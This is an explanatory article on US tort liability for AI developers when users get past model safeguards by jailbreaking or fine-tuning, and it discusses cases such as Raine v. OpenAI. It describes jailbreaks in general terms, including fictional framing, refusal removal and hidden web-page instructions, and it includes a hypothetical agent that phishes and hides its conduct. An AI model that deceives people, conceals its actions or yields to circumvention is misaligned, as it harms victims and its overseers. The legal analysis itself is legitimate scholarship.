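# Developer liability when users circumvent AI safeguards

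## How safeguards are circumvented and what the developer can still control

Developer liability for circumvented safeguards concerns how much the company that built an AI model should pay when someone else defeats its safeguards and uses the model to do harm. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and build others around it, such as filters, monitoring and access checks. People circumvent safeguards mainly through jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, without changing the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Some scholars and safety groups would hold developers liable for foreseeable circumvention. Much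 of the industry, and many advocates of openly released models, would hold the person who misused or modified the model liable instead, or would protect developers who took reasonable precautions.

In a simple fraud case, a company (the developer) has trained a language model and given it safeguards against writing scams. If the model is closed, users can reach it only through the developer's service. A fraudster opens an account, jailbreaks the model and has it write messages that persuade a stranger to transfer her savings. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, run them and change them. The fraudster downloads the model, fine-tunes away its refusals and sends the stranger the same messages. The fraudster is then both the user and the modifier, meaning anyone who changes another developer's model. Often these will be different people, because one person can remove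 the refusals and post the altered copy for others to use. In both cases the victim never dealt with the developer, but the developer can be traced and has money, which may not be true of the fraudster.

Her claim would be in tort, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wronged them, even without a contract between them. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies however much care the defendant took. Products liability applies to those who make or sell defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, but many courts apply something close to a test of reasonable care in disputes over design and warnings.

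Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that American courts will mostly fall back on tort law because AI development is little regulated, and defends negligence as the main basis for claims. Ramakrishnan lists open release among the activities that products liability may not fully cover, and urges courts to widen the duty of care to include economic injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Because this would be a change in the law, a victim of the fraud who has lost only money starts from a weaker position than one who has been physically injured.

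### What the developer can do after release

A negligence claim depends on which precautions the developer could take, leaving aside whether the fraudster's crime is a superseding cause (a later act that ends the developer's responsibility). The developer of a closed model can take many, because every request runs through its systems. It can monitor for signs of fraud, verify who its users are, patch a weakness once it learns of one, and cut off an account. Records from these systems can later serve as evidence of what the developer knew and when.

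Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through their own service. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, warns that this kind of access may add vulnerabilities that are hard to mitigate. But the altered model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can still screen the customer, test the result and withdraw it. A court could also examine the developer's decision to offer fine-tuning.

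Developers lose nearly all control over how a model is used once they release its weights openly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers of open models do not see how people use them and cannot revoke copies that people already hold. They can ask download sites to stop offering the weights, but users can pass copies to one another. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce and easy to ignore. Dedicated hosting platforms are a partial exception, because the host knows which model a customer is running and may cooperate in monitoring it. A fraudster with suitable hardware can avoid this monitoring by running the model at home.

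For an open-weight developer, the decisions that matter come before release: what to leave out of the training data, how hard to test, what to tell downstream users, and whether to publish the weights at all. Developers argue that nobody should be held responsible for conduct they cannot stop. Critics reply that the developer gave up that control voluntarily, knowing it could not get it back. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model, and recommended that developers state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to others. A clear statement would help a court decide which responsibilities someone who modified the model had taken on.

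### How well safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. The strongest systems took longer to break. In two tests of leading systems released six months apart, an expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and it noted that developers can more easily block a type of misuse when few legitimate requests resemble it. Many legitimate requests resemble fraud, since a scam message can look a lot like ordinary business correspondence.

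On its own, the finding that every model tested could be jailbroken helps the developer, because it suggests that no amount of care would have produced a jailbreak-proof model. But the institute also found that more capable models were barely more robust, and that the differences between models depended mostly on how much effort and money developers had put into safeguards. This helps the victim, because negligence law examines that kind of choice.

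In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading closed models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI could not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did so with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. One test cannot show that a model is unbreakable, but this one does show that some companies were protecting their models much better than others in the same year. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already run in production. Lawyers commonly argue that a defendant fell short of reasonable care by showing that competitors took a precaution it did not.

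The evidence is less encouraging for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can remove their trained refusals. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. It described the method as the first to withstand the paper's own set of attacks, both for restricting weapons-related knowledge and for preserving refusals. More than a year later, the UK AI Security Institute still saw only limited progress in defending open-weight systems, including academic prototypes. A developer that skipped tamper-resistant training in 2026 could fairly argue that the technique was unproven.

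If developers remove dangerous material from the training data and the model never learns a skill, users can't unlock that skill by stripping out refusals. The institute called the evidence for this method early and was unsure how precisely it works in practice. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published test results for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from training and then ran its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

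The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but still left it far better at hacking than its predecessor. Either side could use these figures in court. They show that Moonshot took a precaution that reduced performance, but they also show that it had measured the remaining hacking ability before it published the weights. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. This suggests a different defence, that anyone who found Kimi inadequate could have used another model.

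### Marginal risk and causation

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it, which apply to the fraud as follows.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources. Here it is one person sending persuasive messages, with no state or criminal organisation behind them.
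2. **Establish the existing risk.** How much fraud of this type happens without open models?
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These include spam filters, bank checks on unusual transfers and the criminal law.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Against that background, what does the open model add? It may only duplicate what a web search offers, or produce messages that existing filters catch whoever wrote them. The comparison can also be with a closed release, provided the analyst checks how good the closed model's safeguards really are.
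5. **Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Defences change in response to threats, and open models may themselves help, for instance by powering better detectors.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions**, including how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

The paper applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though it stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Its preliminary judgment was that the marginal risk is low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where fine-tuned open models had already caused demonstrated harm. The paper also acknowledged that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, since it does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers already identified.

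The framework matters to liability because a claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the fraudster would have taken the stranger's money anyway, using another model or a template from the web, then the developer's model did not legally cause her loss, even though the fraudster used it. The exclusion for publicly available information in SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, was based on similar reasoning.

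Marginal risk is usually estimated in advance for society as a whole, while legal causation is decided after the event for one fraudster and one victim. A model might add almost nothing to the national total of fraud, yet a fraudster who writes the victim's language badly might have failed without it.

The answer also depends on which failure the victim alleges. If she says the developer should have trained the refusals more thoroughly before publishing the weights, the developer can reply that the fraudster would have fine-tuned those refusals away too, so the omission changed nothing. The weakness of open-weight safeguards therefore helps the developer on causation, and it gives victims a reason to make the more ambitious claim that the developer should not have released the weights at all.

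### The gap between open and closed models

How often the harm "would have happened anyway" depends partly on which other models are available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), also for Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to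 six months where the test data is public but eight to ten where it is private.

For some months, the newest abilities exist only in closed models. If someone jailbreaks a leading closed model to do something no open model can yet do, its developer cannot point to an open substitute until open models catch up. An open-weight developer can point to closed models that had the same ability months earlier, but these count as substitutes only if the wrongdoer could have got past their safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest that how easily this can be done varies a good deal from company to company. The argument that the wrongdoer could have used another model is strongest for the fraud in the opening case, because older open models can write a convincing letter. It is much weaker for an attack that depends on a hacking skill models have only recently acquired.

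Kapoor and colleagues gave a low estimate for cyber risk in 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but later events have made that estimate somewhat less secure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that even an open-weight version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability, would have accelerated cyber incidents without causing a step change. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which had reached that level and been downloadable for more than a month with little visible effect. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. One of Lambert's points is that a working exploit is only one of the steps in an attack. Epoch AI staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from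 the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to bring victims to the page. The need for further steps lowers the overall risk but helps a defendant less in court, because a harm can have several but-for causes, including the exploit if it was a necessary step.

Giving attackers a capability sooner can also matter to causation. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it. Someone robbed in March through a software flaw that the maker was going to fix in June would have kept her money if attackers had not gained the capability until July. Open release cannot be reversed if the buffer turns out to be too short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute sees "a persistent and irreversible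 risk of misuse" in open models' growing cyber skills.

A broader reply to marginal-risk reasoning is that many small contributions can add up. Each new model's baseline includes every model already released. Kimi K3.1 Pro more than doubles Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's hacking test but adds nothing over V4.1-Flash. If every developer may defend itself by pointing to the others' models, none is responsible for the combined harm. A related problem in tort law arises when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Many American courts hold each fire-setter liable, although neither was a but-for cause. Both of those fires reached the house, whereas the fraudster used only one model, so the victim would be asking the court to extend the rule.

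Suppose that, in a hypothetical population of ten million, fraud of this kind already reaches one person in a thousand, and a new model causes it to reach another one in ten thousand. There are now 11,000 victims, 1,000 of them because of the model. Without further evidence about her own fraudster, any one victim can show only about a 9% chance that the model caused her loss. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so all 11,000 claims could fail on causation. A developer deciding beforehand how much care to take would still have to count all 1,000 additional victims.

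## What tort law asks when a third party misuses the model

Even if the victim can prove that the model made the difference, in a negligence claim she must also show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her loss. The developer can argue that the fraudster's crime was a superseding cause. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, considers how these rules apply to AI developers. Outcomes are hard to predict because each state has its own tort law and lay juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" in each case.

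### The negligence claim

American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. RAND concluded that this duty already covers AI developers, even without special legislation. But judges can narrow it. Ramakrishnan cites the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. Under one of its comments, judges should consider public policy before sending a jury claims against ordinary businesses whose customers or neighbours go on to misbehave. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold driving licences. A developer would argue that selling access to a general-purpose model is just as ordinary.

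The fraud victim faces a further difficulty because she lost only money. That difficulty does not arise if a saboteur jailbreaks the model into writing code that shuts down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The patient must still identify something the developer should have done differently.

RAND expects that if most developers take a precaution, courts will treat its absence as strong evidence of negligence, so developers that skip common safety practices should have something comparably rigorous in their place. RAND's list of precautions includes testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring hosted models, securing weights against theft, and releasing systems in ways that make third parties less likely to remove the safeguards. Open-weight developers would struggle with the last of these because fine-tuning easily removes refusals. In Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and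 Anderljung write that a court may also treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if legislators wrote the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

Industry practice gives less guidance where the industry disagrees. According to another Lawfare article, a definition of "reasonable" software development has long been elusive, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. Official standards could help, because compliance would give a developer persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof.

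The patient must also link the breach to her injury, for instance with evidence that monitoring accounts would have stopped this saboteur in time.

The developer would then blame the saboteur. According to RAND, most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm, even deliberately, if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. In those courts, a jailbreak would not automatically count as a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability. But foreseeability is flexible. Some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others sometimes refuse to impose liability even when it was. RAND thought states might well reach different conclusions about AI misuse, as they have about guns.

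Public debate about AI misuse and the precautions that leading developers take both make it easier to prove that a developer foresaw misuse. A company that trained its model to refuse requests for malware can't easily claim that it never expected them. In 2024 developers could still argue that many of these risks were novel and had not yet materialised, but each incident weakens that argument.

Scholars disagree about how firmly the law supports liability for enabling someone else's wrong. The *Restatement (Third)* treats claims against remote defendants much like any other negligence claim. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) warn in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* that this misstates the law, because courts have well-established doctrines that limit remote actors' liability. They discuss gun makers whose marketing arguably makes it easier for criminals to get guns. A court that shared their view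 would want more than foreseeability before holding a developer liable for a jailbreak.

### Whether release itself can be negligent

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, expects that developers would not be liable for negligence in most jailbreak cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines that OpenAI does all the standard fine-tuning, testing and evaluation before releasing a model, and that someone then jailbreaks it to run a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

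Weil argues that courts examine only a narrow set of choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have released the model at all.

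Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the RAND report, thinks this underrates negligence. Courts have sometimes treated engaging in an activity at all as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan adds that society tolerates unnecessary driving but not the release of a model that carries a significant risk of dangerous behaviour. Juries receive only broad instructions about reasonable care and are unlikely to excuse a developer on the grounds that nobody knew how to prevent the harm.

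These precedents are of limited help to a jailbreak victim, because a drug too harmful for anyone to use is very different from a model that most people use for ordinary work. Ramakrishnan's reply to Weil also focuses on models that behave dangerously by themselves. Where users do the harm, Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims early so that fear of liability does not keep useful capabilities off the market. Weil may therefore have overstated the legal obstacle but still be right about how most jailbreak cases would end. The patient's best chance would probably be against a company that released an unusually dangerous capability knowing that its safeguards would fail.

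### Strict liability and near misses

Weil proposes that courts treat the creation of frontier AI (the most capable models) as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that strict liability would lead developers to look for precautions beyond the standard ones and to delay a release when the best available safeguards were not good enough. Judges would no longer need to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

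Others have proposed narrower versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a model bill limited to catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone develop a bioweapon. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* reports that the Legal Priorities Project recommended that the US Senate impose strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly released weights.

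Strict liability works badly when the harm is larger than the developer can pay, because once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, a bigger one costs it nothing more. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for harms that could easily have been catastrophes. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2bn, so each participant receives a further $20m on top of compensation. A comparable misuse case might involve a jailbroken model that helped someone make a toxin that injured a dozen people but could have killed thousands.

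Weil acknowledges serious obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have been reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. The scheme also depends on how often near misses occur. If there are 1,000 for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. Weil still proposes both strict liability and punitive damages, which are named in the subtitle of *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

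Ramakrishnan treats insolvency as a reason to prefer negligence. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything if either disaster happens, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, which would save the company. This incentive works only if juries reliably reward extra care. Weil's proposal has a similar limit, since it works only if near misses are common.

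### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for all misuse is that it covers too much. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into someone's crypto wallet, or send email so efficiently that a criminal reaches more victims with malware. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable just for releasing such a model. A general-purpose model also has so many possible uses that its developer would find it hard to foresee misuse or insure against it. But Ramakrishnan also rejects as "indefensible" the view, attributed to some in the industry, that developers should owe nothing for misuse.

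The objection depends on benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. In a hypothetical release, the developer earns $3m before paying for safeguards, reasonable safeguards cost $2m, and $2m of expected harm from misuse remains. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it gains $1m and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm too and would lose $1m, so it holds the model back. Society then loses $4m if the release would have brought other people $5m of benefits, but saves $1m if it would have brought them none. Release is worthwhile for society whenever these outside benefits exceed $1m, but neither rule makes the developer take them into account.

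Weil would reward those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. In the hypothetical case, a $5m grant would turn the developer's $1m loss into a $4m gain. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. A general subsidy would also leave developers with a reason to suppress particular capabilities.

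Suppose the $5m of benefits goes to people who use the model to find weaknesses in their own computers, and the developer can eliminate the $2m of harm by making the model refuse all such requests. If the developer loses no revenue by refusing, it keeps the grant and saves $2m, but society gives up $5m of benefits to avoid $2m of harm. A subsidy tied to specific capabilities could correct this, but Ramakrishnan thinks one is unlikely.

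Weil argued in 2024 that excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause is a badly targeted subsidy. On that view, the subsidy makes sense only if liability would reduce the benefits to others by more than it reduced the risks, and if no better subsidy is available. Neither scholar quantifies those benefits or risks.

A compromise would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan also objects to this, first because courts have generally refused to apply such liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Second, the *Restatement (Third)* excludes activities in common usage, and dangerous capabilities may soon be common. Third, the boundary is hard to draw. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated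 code, or only in simple code, would. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could decide only by weighing risks and justifications, which it would do more openly under negligence.

A legislature could override the doctrinal obstacles. The argument from outside benefits is much weaker for pathogen design than for hacking skills, because few people need to design pathogens for legitimate work, while defenders need hacking skills all the time. A statute limited to biological weapons would therefore sacrifice far fewer of those benefits than a general rule.

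Products liability could be another route to strict liability, one that discourages safeguards. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains that under the Third Restatement's products rules, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker manifestly intended. Developers intend a filter to block harmful content, so every successful jailbreak would count as a malfunction, however well designed the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A company with no filter would avoid that claim but might well lose a negligence case.

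### Guns, components and security tools

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun makers and dealers from most liability for crimes that other people commit with their products. Weil attributes the Act mainly to the politics of gun control. It doesn't apply to AI, so developers can cite it only as a policy that legislators might copy.

Weil also thinks AI models differ from guns because developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. This distinction is strongest for a closed model asked to help with a biological weapon. It is weaker for fraud, which is harder to block without refusing legitimate requests, and for open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove.

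Cases about component parts give developers a better precedent when someone else modifies the model. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable under strict liability or negligence. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the hazards of every product used with their own. Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a university that licenses a model, fine-tunes it carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and harms a patient. On this reasoning, the original developer should not be liable for an error the university introduced, unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless.

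The comparison between a model and a component part fits less well when someone modifies the model to remove its refusals. The dangerous capability usually came from the original training, and the modification only made it easier to reach. A victim could argue that the model was defective before it was modified.

The closest comparison for a model's hacking skills is open-source security tools. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that security experts generally think such tools help defenders more than they help attackers, who will often get hold of them anyway. By that reasoning, publishing a model with strong hacking skills could be reasonable even if it enabled some attacks. But Ramakrishnan calls AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence an open empirical question, and a court would need evidence about the particular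 model.

### Rhode Island's H 8052

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358 of 2025, for cases in which an AI system does something wrongful but no person is clearly at fault. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did. The victims may be unable to name any precaution that would have prevented this. Under SB 358, the developer would be liable if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

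The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052, 2026) takes the same approach. Four representatives introduced the bill on 27 February 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee; the published text records no vote. The bill would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system causes injury through conduct that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a human adult did it. Developers would not be liable under the bill for conduct that the user, or anyone who modified the system, intended or negligently caused.

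That exclusion covers most deliberate jailbreaks. The fraudster intended to deceive the victim and the saboteur intended to disable the hospital, so neither victim could use the new rule. The bill also counts some people who fine-tune an existing model as developers, but this wouldn't help someone defrauded with a copy whose safeguards had been removed, because the user still intended the fraud. The original developer could be strictly liable if a stranger hides instructions in a web page that an innocent person's AI agent then reads, because the stranger is arguably neither the user nor a modifier.

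Victims not covered by the new rule could still sue in negligence, but the bill would give developers an absolute defence to those claims as well. A developer would avoid liability by proving that the model had met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Some jailbreaks give the model a false but innocent-sounding reason for a request. If a careful human copywriter would have believed the same story, the developer could argue that the defence applies. If that argument succeeded, the bill would defeat a negligence claim that the victim could otherwise have brought.

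## Defences in court: user misuse, Section 230 and free speech

OpenAI has pleaded user misuse most fully in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam was both the user and the person harmed, whereas the fraudster and the saboteur hurt strangers. But OpenAI says Adam got around ChatGPT's safeguards, so the case may show how far a user's circumvention protects a developer.

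### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answers

The family argues in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI weakened the safeguards before Adam got around them. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content outright. Five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, although ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted text.

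The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the company never ended a conversation. The family infers from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. On self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in those tests but 73.5% in longer conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

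In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT responded to a question from Adam with crisis resources, then answered it when he said he was building a character. Claiming a fictional purpose is among the simplest ways to circumvent AI safeguards. According to the family, ChatGPT taught Adam to do this, because it had earlier offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, OpenAI blamed the death, at least in part, on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Futurism. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025) reports that the company also relied on its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safeguards, and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That number could help either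 side, because it suggests both that the safeguard often worked and that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

In a statement reported by PC Gamer, OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that Adam had used ChatGPT as the company built it to work.

On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Murphy did not rule on misuse in the order. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding.

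### When misuse defeats a claim

User misuse does not automatically defeat a claim. Under California's standard jury instruction on defective products, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the award. For example, if a jury set damages at $10m and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the plaintiff would recover $7m.

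OpenAI will probably find it hardest to prove that the use was "unforeseeable", because its own terms show that it expected attempts to bypass safeguards, and fictional framing was a well-known way to do so long before 2025. The terms may help OpenAI more when the jury divides fault, because they show that the user broke a rule. But a jury may not hold a 16-year-old to them, and the injured hospital patient never agreed to any terms.

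A stranger like the patient usually has no fault that would reduce her damages, so the court must decide how to divide them between the developer and the wrongdoer. In a California negligence case, each defendant generally owes all of the victim's economic losses but only its own share of other losses, such as pain and suffering. If the patient has $4m in medical costs and lost earnings and $6m in pain and suffering, and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer and 80% to the saboteur, the developer would owe the full $4m plus $1.2m (20% of the $6m). It could seek a contribution from the saboteur, but the saboteur may have no money.

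Courts are starting to see claims by third parties. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The widow could reply that a developer need only foresee the general kind of misuse, not a particular user's intentions.

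Circumvention can also support a claim against the developer. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had presented its products as safer than they were. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent. If a company advertises a safeguard that users can easily evade, the advertising may be misleading even if the user was at fault for evading it.

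### What the Garcia order decided

The leading early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, and that the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

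A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide either question. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

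The case did not involve a jailbreak, but the order is relevant to cases that do. The judge allowed the product claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Someone harmed by a jailbreak would therefore do better to challenge weak monitoring or poor identity checks than the wording of a particular answer.

### Section 230, step by step

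Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason people generally can't sue Facebook over what its users post. A developer would have to meet three conditions to get its protection.

1. The developer must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which broadly means one that gives many users access to a server. ChatGPT fits easily. A developer that only publishes weights fits less well, because a fraudster running the model at home connects to no server.
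2. The claim must treat the developer as the publisher or speaker of the content. Some design claims fall outside this. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's driving speed, because their claim did not depend on what anyone had posted.
3. The content must come from someone else. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider, so a user and a developer could both qualify. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

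The third condition causes developers the most trouble, because a language model composes its answers. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not cover chatbots. Semafor quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework."

Courts have only begun to address the issue. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two March 2026 rulings about scam advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck*, the court refused Meta Section 230 protection because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. In *Suddeth*, Meta kept its protection because the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms spread the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because the court held that federal securities law barred their claims.

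The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think *Bouck* was wrong about Section 230. They argue that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This argument is awkward for a developer that has trained its model to refuse unlawful requests, since the model is meant to respond differently to them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a court held that a website did not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate what users post.

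The same test can produce different results for different jailbreaks. Suppose the fraudster pastes in a finished scam letter about a frozen bank account, says it is for a staff training exercise, and asks the model to correct the spelling. All the lies came from the fraudster, and correcting the spelling did not make the letter fraudulent, so the developer would have a respectable argument that the content came from someone else.

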